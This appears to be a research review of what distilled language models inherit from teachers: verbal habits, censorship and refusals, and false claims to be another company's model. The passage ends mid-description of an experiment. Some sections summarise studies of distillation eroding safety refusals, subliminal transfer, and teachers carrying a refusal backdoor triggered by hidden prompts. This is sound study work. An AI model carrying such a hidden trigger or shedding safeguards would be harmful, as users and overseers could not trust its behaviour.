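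Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how few examples a model needs to pick up a verbal habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on correct reasoning traces whose sentences opened with that word. The model wrote "wait" 1.6 times per 1,000 tokens after training on 64 traces and 7.5 times after 512, a higher rate than in most released reasoning models.

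### Where reasoning models get "wait"

Some developers had treated the growing use of the word "wait" during reinforcement learning as a sign that models were discovering how to reconsider their work. To check whether the word was already in the training data, Kou's team compared models trained on another model's reasoning traces with models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning (zero-RL).

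Of 14 models that were fine-tuned on traces and whose base model didn't use the word "wait", 13 adopted it. Only one of 18 zero-RL runs from such bases did, although their accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In one of these runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but the model wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The one fine-tuned model that didn't adopt "wait", Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that students copy the particular words in their traces.

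These released models differ in more than their training data, so comparing them isn't enough to isolate the cause. OLMo-3's developers published its intermediate stages, so its word use can be compared from one stage to the next. It hardly used "wait" after the first stage of pre-training, then used it four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. The experiment with 64 and 512 traces confirms that training on such data is enough to produce the habit.

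A model can reason well without "wait". After the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the student with 512 traces, the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. In a version of OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, however, "wait" followed 73.7% of passages into which the researchers had inserted an arithmetic error, compared with 25.4% of correct ones. An inherited word can help a model catch mistakes, but its frequency alone doesn't show whether it does.

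The copying extends beyond a single word. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled Qwen model with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on competition maths. The student's use of human-sounding hesitations and logical connectors closely resembled R1's. The student may already have had some of these habits before distillation. To separate them from inherited habits, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how likely the teacher and the original student would each have been to write each sentence in a distilled model's trace. A sentence counts as inherited if only the teacher was likely to write it, and as shared if both were.

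### How decoding amplifies a habit

A student can use a phrase more often than its teacher did even if it has learned the teacher's rate exactly. The cause is decoding, the procedure that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Many systems set a temperature T below 1, which favours likely tokens. It changes a token's probability p as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible tokens)

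Take an opening word that begins 60% of the training answers. How much lower temperatures amplify it depends on how the other 40% divides.

| Temperature | One rival opening at 40% | Four rival openings at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, every answer starts the same way. Lowering the temperature also makes rarer habits less frequent. In the case with four rival openings, each rival falls from 10% to about 4% at a temperature of 0.6.

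Kou and colleagues found that, after zero-RL, lowering OLMo-3's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised its use of "wait" from about 12 to 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The base model's rate barely changed, from 4.9 to 5.1. Part of the increase may come from loops, in which each "wait" makes another more likely, since 29% of the trained model's answers ran until they hit the length limit.

Sun's classifier, however, could barely distinguish answers produced by different decoding methods. Its best accuracy on any pair of methods was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. The two findings are compatible because a difference in how often a model uses a phrase appears only across many answers. A single answer that begins with "Certainly!" looks the same whether the model opens that way 60% of the time or always.

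### Habits shared by named models

Users often post that one company's model sounds like another's. These posts are useful leads, but they often omit the exact model version, and Wu's review found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on customer-service tasks. A Gemini model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's wording matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.02. The closest model from another company was the thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, at 3.86, while GPT-5 scored 2.50. Kimi and Claude both greeted progress with "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", but GPT-5 did not.

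This resemblance is consistent with distillation but doesn't establish it. The version of Kimi-K2 without thinking also scored 3.67, and Moonshot first released that model before Sonnet 4.5 existed, so any Claude habits in it came from earlier Claude models or some other source. To test distillation's effect, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude completing such tasks. On a measure of optional habits in using software tools, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a cruder measure of the same behaviour, it became more similar to both models. General improvement at a task can therefore look like imitation unless the comparison includes a model that wasn't the teacher.

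The best-documented case of a verbal habit passing between named models involves models from a single company. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward tended to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality wrote 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. As goblin mentions increased in the Nerdy personality's responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

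OpenAI then found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common, the model's outputs become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes the words more common still. OpenAI did not report how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the fine-tuning data and how much from reinforcement learning.

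## Whether refusals and political censorship pass to the student

Almost every answer a teacher writes shows its style, but a teacher refuses only certain requests. A student's training data therefore contains few refusals unless the prompts touch the subjects that trigger them. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of restriction. Global censorship covers requests that most companies' models refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Local censorship is specific to one developer's model, as when DeepSeek's R1 refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A Western company that distils a Chinese model will usually want its student to have the global censorship but not the local censorship.

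### How refusals enter the training data

Early chatbot datasets contained refusals because they recorded ChatGPT's answers as users received them. Many replies in collections such as ShareGPT began with phrases like "As an AI language model" or "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A student fine-tuned on these replies learns to refuse in the same words. Developers can search for these phrases and delete the answers that contain them.

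Slanted answers are harder to find than refusals. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models treated as safe. R1 refused 2.7% of them outright. For the rest, it skipped its reasoning and gave a template-like answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times. A filter that looked only for apologies would miss nearly all of these answers.

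A developer can also ask a teacher model for censored text. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Any censorship a student learned this way would come from the developer's instructions, not Claude's own rules.

### Refusals in base models

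Refusals also reach models through ordinary web text, and chatbot answers posted online are only part of the reason. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. The researchers counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests.

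ChatGPT output on the web could explain some of these refusals. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were trained after ChatGPT's release. Commenters on the post added that the developers of the later Qwen2 had used older Qwen models to write pre-training data, so they may have deliberately trained a Qwen "base" model on an assistant's text. But Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, an older model with a public training corpus, refused 13% of them, and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant.

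A model can learn to refuse without ever seeing a chatbot's output. People decline requests too, and one of the researchers came to think that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online. ChatGPT text in the training data may still have changed how models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims not to understand the request, while the newer base models' refusals often sounded like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's text.

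To find the mechanism behind refusals, the researchers then took the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma. The base models refused more when the researchers added this pattern to them, and almost stopped refusing when they removed it. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism that base models already have, which may be why a student needs few examples to start refusing.

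### CTGT's test of a censored teacher

CTGT, a company that distils models for businesses, tested whether a teacher's political censorship passes to a student that learns only finance from it. For *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran the teacher on their own servers during the censorship test, so a hosting company's filters couldn't affect its answers.

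The test pairs each question about China with a similar question about another country. One pair asks about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Without the second question, a model that avoided all grim subjects would look politically censored. Four judge models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged their scores. The matched gap is the average difference between the China score and the control score within a pair. These are the results for the 76 pairs on core political topics:

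| Model | China questions | Control questions | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student taught by DeepSeek did not differ significantly from the untouched model. Another 76 pairs concerned politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was +32.02, while the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps between +2.58 and +3.94. The judges also seem reliable. In the Hacker News post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder (cgorlla) reported a correlation of 0.948 between the judges' scores and 96 human scores.

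This is good evidence about narrow distillation, but it doesn't settle what broad distillation does. Several readers pointed out under the founder's post that the training data covered only finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. The dataset was also small, with 220 training prompts and 181 completions kept for fine-tuning, according to a passage one reader quoted from CTGT's article. DeepSeek's text may also not have changed the student much in any respect, because the version that learned from its own corrected mistakes did equally well on financial reasoning.

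CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. But according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company built the DeepSeek-taught model only for research and does not use Chinese models in the ones it sells. Semafor also notes that CTGT tested only one teacher-student pair and did not test general safety refusals.

### Censorship in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

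DeepSeek itself carried out a much larger distillation, fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples, and published the results. Outside researchers have since measured the students' censorship and reached very different figures. Naseh's team gave all six students the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave three of the Qwen students 1,455 prompts that others had collected as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama student to remove the censorship, and its model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, reports the original student's score on a test of over 1,000 examples.

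| Audit | Students | Censorship found |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | all six | 0.15 to 0.30% of prompts |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | refusals on 25 to 44% of prompts |
| Perplexity | Llama 70B | score of 80.53 for evasive or sanitised answers |

The prompts account for some of the disagreement. About 90% of the prompts Naseh's team used came from Reddit and Twitter, whereas one of Cyberey and Evans's two collections consists of questions an earlier Qwen assistant had refused. The way the researchers started each answer may matter more. In Cyberey and Evans's audit, nearly all refusals of sensitive prompts came after the student closed its reasoning section without writing anything in it. The 32-billion-parameter student refused 41.6% of prompts this way, out of 43.6% that it refused in total. DeepSeek recommends a prompt format that forces the model to begin reasoning.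 If Naseh's team used it and Cyberey and Evans did not, the students Naseh's team tested would have had far fewer chances to refuse this way, but neither paper tests this explanation. Prompts do affect how models handle these subjects. One commenter on the CTGT founder's post found that DeepSeek V4 Pro would often discuss Tiananmen Square once a system prompt had told it that it was Claude.

Counting refusals also understates the censorship. The students in Cyberey and Evans's audit skipped their reasoning but did not refuse on a further 33 to 44% of sensitive prompts, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's position. The students skipped their reasoning on at most about 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones.

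High rates in a Qwen student don't prove that it learned censorship from R1, because Alibaba's own models avoid some of the same subjects and this audit did not include the original Qwen models. The Llama student is a better test. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to list the topics that different models refuse. The Llama student refused questions about Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek had used to build it, answered them.

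The form of the refusals also suggests that they came from R1. The Llama student typically left its reasoning empty and then wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", just as R1 does. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't identify where a refusal came from, and they did not have DeepSeek's training data. Still, Llama is unlikely to have started refusing the same topics in exactly the same words independently. Naseh's team likewise thinks the 800,000 samples plausibly included some censored answers.

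### Whether protective refusals survive

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic claimed that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build to prevent misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The post included no test of this claim, but there are good reasons to expect it to be at least partly true. Anthropic says the distillers mostly sought coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, so their data probably contained few harmful requests for Claude to refuse. Some protections also work outside the model, including account bans and separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and a student can't learn these by imitating answers.

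The R1 students provide some evidence, because their safety can be compared with both parents'. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama 70B student, its original Llama model and R1 on four sets of harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
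| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than the original Llama on every test. On two of them it was also less safe than R1, so imitating R1 can't fully explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened Llama's earlier safety training. But the student did 11 points better than Llama on hateful and toxic requests. It also refused slightly more harmless prompts, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

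Later work supports the idea that distillation erodes refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests, even as they got better at the tasks. The template placed around each training prompt made this loss of safety worse. All of these experiments used LoRA, so the size of the effect may differ when a developer updates all of the model's weights.

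The teacher's text can make a student less safe even if each answer looks safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that trained on safe responses from R1 and still produced harmful ones. The researchers attributed this to risky patterns in the reasoning traces, including a lack of safety awareness. Removing every sample with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. A teacher with weakened refusals may also pass on some of that weakness through harmless text. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 teachers whose internal activity the researchers had altered.

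But distillation does not always make a student more harmful. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares the six R1 students with their original models on Chinese-language tests. The students were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content, but they gave harmful responses somewhat less often. Additional safety training reduced harmful responses further.

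These studies show that a student can lose protections it already had, but none of them used a teacher as cautious as Claude, and R1 failed many of Zhou's tests. Whether a student would gain protections from a cautious teacher depends on how many harmful requests the distiller includes and whether the distiller keeps the teacher's refusals.

### What makes transfer more likely

A small number of censored examples is enough to pass censorship to the student if they cover the right subject. Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes. With 10 added answers, the student censored its responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced each of the 10 slanted answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate rose to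 98.5%, probably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

The student's scores in maths and science changed little, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship. The student also censored more questions on sensitive Chinese topics other than Taiwan, and it began to answer some unrelated science questions without reasoning first. Together with CTGT's result, this suggests that the subject of the data matters more than its volume. On-topic examples making up about 1% of a small dataset were enough to transfer censorship, while CTGT detected no transfer from a dataset without such examples.

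Whether a refusal passes to the student also depends on the form of the training signal, especially when the behaviour is rare. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines teachers with a refusal backdoor, which made them refuse almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' full token probabilities could pick up substantially more. A company that distils through an API normally gets only the text, so its student is less likely to inherit a refusal whose trigger is missing from the company's prompts.

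A student's earlier training also affects whether it censors its answers. GPT-OSS-120B already answered questions about China openly, and nothing in CTGT's financial data trained it to stop. A student that already avoids these questions could continue to do so whichever teacher wrote its data, and auditors might then wrongly attribute the censorship to the teacher. CTGT's founder says that the company plans to repeat the experiment with a Chinese student model such as Qwen. That test will need the original Qwen model as a control, to show how much it censored before training on the teacher's data.

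## How often models claim to be another company's model

An identity claim is a model's statement about which model it is or who made it. Such a claim seems to be clearer evidence of a teacher's influence than censorship is, because it can include the other company's name. Models from many developers have made false identity claims since 2023. How often they do so is harder to establish, because a model may give its own name in one answer and a rival's in the next.

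### Cases since 2023

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an early case. The Hindu reported that it had declined to answer a question by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", as though OpenAI's rules applied to it. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied on December 9, 2023 that the company had accidentally included ChatGPT outputs in the web data it used to train Grok. He called the problem very rare in the reply, which the Daily Dot reproduced.

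Google's models made more explicit mistakes in Chinese at around the same time. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects reports of such cases. In one, Gemini Pro called itself Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. In another, Google's earlier chatbot Bard confirmed in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, denied that Google had, and gave the same answer when the user switched to English. In a third, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept OpenAI as its developer and directed a user who wanted its API to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and said the two models had similar training data.

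DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gave contradictory answers about its identity. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a writer asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether it was smarter than Gemini, and it called itself ChatGPT several times. When another editor asked directly whether it was ChatGPT, it answered no and identified itself as DeepSeek-V3.

By 2026 some models were claiming to be Claude. The online post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to a plain "hi". It also reports false claims by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the tester asked in Chinese for its name, it said ChatGPT, and when asked which company had developed it, it said DeepSeek. So false identity claims aren't limited to models from the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

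### Four surveys

Li and colleagues ran the earliest of four surveys, and the other three followed in 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models in January for *Just Ask*, mainly to study their hidden instructions, and recorded which developer each model named. The post about Kimi and Claude describes a survey of 102 models in March. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), published in August, reports the most recent survey.

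| Survey | Models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | up to 77, stopping at the first sign of confusion | 7 models (26%) confused |
| Zheng and colleagues, January 2026 | 41 | up to 20 attempts in varied phrasings | 11 models (27%) named another developer |
| March 2026 sweep | 102 | 32 prompts, 56 calls per model | 38 models (37%) named another model at least once |
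| Krishna and Jain, August 2026 | 16 | 9 or 12 indirect prompts, ten conversations on each | direct false claims in 0 to 82% of a model's conversations |

The first three results count models, while the fourth counts conversations. A model is among the 38 whether it gave a wrong name once in March or constantly, and most were closer to once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale claimed another identity in 77% of its responses, Kimi K2.5 in 39%, Step 3.5 Flash (from the Chinese company StepFun) in 27%, Mercury 2 in 23% and DeepSeek V3 in 16%. The other 33 had lower rates. The post's introduction gives the total as 36, but the results section lists 64 of the 102 models as consistent, which leaves 38.

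The 2024 figure of 26% covers six types of identity confusion defined by Li and colleagues, including claiming an ability the model lacks and inaccurately describing its own purpose. The most common type, at 63% of the confusion they observed, was naming the wrong creator. Models almost never called themselves by another model's name. Spark, the subject of the earlier complaints, made no mistakes and now answered every question about its identity with the same prepared introduction. The 26% is approximate because the paper's count of confused models varies from six to eight.

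The researchers also compared how often each part of speech appeared in text from the confused models and from the models they claimed to be. The frequencies differed, so the researchers concluded that the claims were hallucinations and not signs of copying. This comparison can help rule out a relabelled copy of another model, but a model trained on some of another model's text could still write differently from it overall.

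False names also affect whether people want to use a model. Li's team described hypothetical examples of different errors to 208 users and asked whether they would still use the model for tasks such as writing or study. Willingness fell by 35 to 41% for the six types of identity confusion, compared with 14% for a model that says 3.11 is larger than 3.8 and 28% for one that answers the same question inconsistently. For personal entertainment, however, identity confusion made people more willing to use the model. About 30% of respondents thought the most likely cause of the confusion was that the model had plagiarised another.

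In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues counted a claim only if it named a different developer, so naming the wrong version from the right company didn't count. They questioned the 11 models that had made such claims again in other ways. Six never named the right developer, two sometimes did, and three corrected themselves when the researchers showed them details of the API they were running on. Five models claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some named more than one company.

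One of the models that named DeepSeek gave a partly correct answer. The German company TNG released it but had built it from DeepSeek's published models, so most of its training came from DeepSeek. The count of 11 may be slightly off, because the breakdown includes a developer, Morph, that is missing from the paper's list of tested models.

Krishna and Jain avoided asking outright, because they expected models to answer direct questions correctly. One of their prompts describes a detective in a low-budget film who traces the model's origins and has to point at the organisation responsible. Another imagines a museum exhibit about the model in 50 years' time and asks how its label would continue after "This creation was developed by". A Gemini model put the questions. If the answer was evasive, it followed up to three times, more directly each time. A stronger Gemini model then read the whole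 conversation and gave one of four verdicts: the right identity, a direct false claim, a hedged or role-played false claim, or no clear claim. The researchers calculated two rates from these:

strict rate = direct false claims / all conversations

lenient rate = (direct + hedged or role-played false claims) / all conversations

MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rates, 82% strict and 96% lenient, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus (74% and 92%) and Step 3.5 Flash (66% and 81%). Small or fast versions of GPT and Grok scored near zero, as did Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The developers the models named most often were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

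The rates fell sharply in newer versions of the same models. Kimi's strict rate dropped from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, Qwen's from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus, and MiniMax's by about 20 points between M2.5 and M2.7. Each version had at least 90 conversations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain drops this large. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, though they did not test this. Spark's prepared introduction suggests that iFlytek had already done something similar by 2024. A low rate in one version is therefore weak evidence about what earlier versions learned.

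### The right family but the wrong version

Even a model that names the right company often can't identify which of that company's models it is. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as the small Haiku or the larger Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In a normal chat, the system prompt supplies this information.

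The same quick experiment, posted on December 5, 2026, found that the models also judged their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general capability. Web access and tools for running code barely changed these estimates. When a model did revise its estimate, it had usually worked out when its training data ended and assumed it must be a model released after that date.

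Models are even worse at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models guessed which of the ten had written a given text. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance, and only four ever named themselves. GPT and Claude models received 97.7% of the guesses, although they made up only 40% of the writers. So a model that can name its family when asked may still fail to recognise its own text. Models tend to guess the best-known names, and companies with well-known models also dominate the false identity claims.

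### Why the rates can't be compared directly

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate in the March sweep. Zheng and colleagues had tested the same model two months earlier, but DeepSeek is not among the developers of the 11 models they found confused about their identity. One probable reason for the difference is that the March sweep searched the model's reasoning trace as well as its final answer. The post's example of this model calling itself ChatGPT comes from a trace, so a user who saw only the final answer might have missed the claim.

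The number of attempts also matters when a survey counts any model that ever gives a wrong name. If a model names a rival in a fraction p of its answers, and each answer is independent, the chance of catching it at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that claims to be another company's model in 2% of its answers has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 answers and a 68% chance in 56. The March sweep could therefore have found more models making such claims than the January survey even if models had been equally reliable in both.

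A system prompt can completely change which model a language model claims to be. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt telling it which model it was. They then had it choose between the names GPT and Gemini for a list of words such as "I" and "they". When the line said it was ChatGPT, it matched GPT to the first-person words and Gemini to the others about 98% of the time. When the line said it was Gemini, this fell to 6%. The equivalent figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell less under a false identity, from 81% to 44%. Surveys that use no system prompt measure what training left in the model, but answers given under a system prompt may reflect only what the operator wrote there.

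Testers can't always tell whether a model has been given a system prompt. The three surveys from 2026 all used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies hosting a model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared the input these companies billed for identical messages. For 19 of 95 hosted copies of open models, the host billed for more input than other hosts of the same model did, which suggests added text or a different message format. In a separate check of developers' own models, a one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o, 90 to 93 with Kimi K3 and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Parikh could not see the added text, so it's unclear whether it included the models' names.

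The March sweep excluded 25 models because unexpected token counts showed that every available host added hidden instructions. This check can miss some additions. Parikh found five models that knew the current date even though the billed tokens covered only the question. The excluded models included MiniMax-M2.5 and Grok 4.1, which Krishna and Jain later tested through OpenRouter. Hidden text may therefore have influenced both their highest rate and one of their near-zero rates. However, Krishna and Jain sent their own system prompts, which replace the host's text on some systems but not others.

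A host can also serve the wrong model. Parikh identified 92 of 96 hosted copies as the model they were sold as, but one host was running Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That copy called itself Gemma 4, so a survey that relied on the host's label would have counted a correct answer as a false identity claim.

Software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without the template. With it, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". This shows that formatting alone can change how models describe themselves, though the study didn't count how often they gave a false name.

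In the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some Mistral and Qwen models gave wrong names only in answer to Chinese prompts, so an English-only survey would have missed these errors. Li and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures by questioning models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Their 26% figure may therefore overstate how often users who write in a model's main language would see a false claim.

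The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash "Which version of Claude are you?", and both replied that they were Claude 2.0. This shows that the models would accept a false premise, but not whether they would call themselves Claude without one. One question in the March sweep favored the correct answer instead, because it asked each model whether it was the model named on its label, and a model that tends to agree would say yes.

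Less obvious changes of wording can also change the identity a model claims. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, StepFun's Step3 claimed to be DeepSeek-R1 under three phrasings and GPT-4 in a role-play. It named StepFun only when the question appealed to authority, for example by citing a regulation. Microsoft's Phi-4 claimed to be an OpenAI model when the question appealed to authority, but named Microsoft under four other phrasings.

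Role-play makes it especially unclear what counts as a claim. If a model writes a detective story in which the detective accuses OpenAI, the choice may reflect the model's training, or it may only reflect that OpenAI is famous. Krishna and Jain acknowledge this problem, and their lenient rate includes such answers. They also checked some of the AI judge's verdicts by hand and found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. This makes the strict rate less reliable but doesn't affect the lenient rate, which includes both. The judge's instructions also don't cover answers that give the right model family but the wrong version, a mistake that current models often make.

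Surveys also differ in whether they let a model take back a wrong answer. Krishna and Jain's judge recorded a direct false claim even if the model gave its correct name elsewhere in the conversation. When the March tester told Qwen3.5 Plus its real name, it immediately agreed that it was Qwen and not a Google model. Kimi K2.5 said in one run that it would be sceptical if told it wasn't Claude, but in another that it would have to take the possibility seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights.

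## Why a student takes its teacher's name, and how much behaviour comes with it

A model can end up using another model's name for three reasons. Its training data may contain sentences such as "I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI", which it learns to repeat. The data may instead contain the other model's prose without its name, and the student connects that prose with a name it learned in pre-training. Or the developer may never have firmly taught the model a name, so it gives the best-known name for an AI assistant, which can happen even if it had no teacher.

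### Copied names and default names

A student learns its teacher's name the same way it learns any other answer. Collections of chatbot conversations usually include some in which a user asks who made the assistant, and training teaches the student to give the teacher's reply. Developers can easily search a fine-tuning dataset for rival names and replace them with their own, so one commenter on LessWrong doubted that copied names could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 has claimed to be Claude. The objection is weaker for pre-training data, where replacing every "Claude" with "Kimi" would make accurate news articles false.

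A model can acquire a default name without any chatbot conversations in its fine-tuning data. Pre-training data contains a lot of text about AI assistants, so a base model learns which names go with them. If post-training makes the model act as an assistant but doesn't give it a name, its most likely answer to "What are you called?" is a name from that text. LessWrong users report that models with training data from before 2022 may call themselves Siri, while newer ones often say ChatGPT. *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026), a survey of 190 models, argues that soon after ChatGPT's release, virtually any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it.

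According to the same survey, the default came to depend more on context as other assistants appeared in web text. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when prompted in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, perhaps because Alibaba had taught them their own name mainly in Chinese. Some stray answers are hard to explain by distillation. An OpenAI model told a French-speaking user to call it Google Assistant, and a Mistral model answered in Japanese that it was simply called Bing.

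A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is more likely to have a specific source for it. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. If the name is ChatGPT, though, consistency doesn't show whether the model got it from a teacher or is giving a default answer. The assistant versions of OLMo consistently claimed to be ChatGPT, but a model with no such teacher would be expected to do the same by default. Claude is a less obvious default, so consistent claims to be Claude are somewhat better evidence of Claude text in the training data.

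### Fine-tuning with the names removed

In July 2026 Ziqian Zhong posted an experiment on LessWrong that tested whether a student can learn its teacher's name from text that never mentions it. Zhong took everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset of prompts and answers written by people. He left out prompts that asked for chatbot role-play or came with a system message, since they might hint at an identity.

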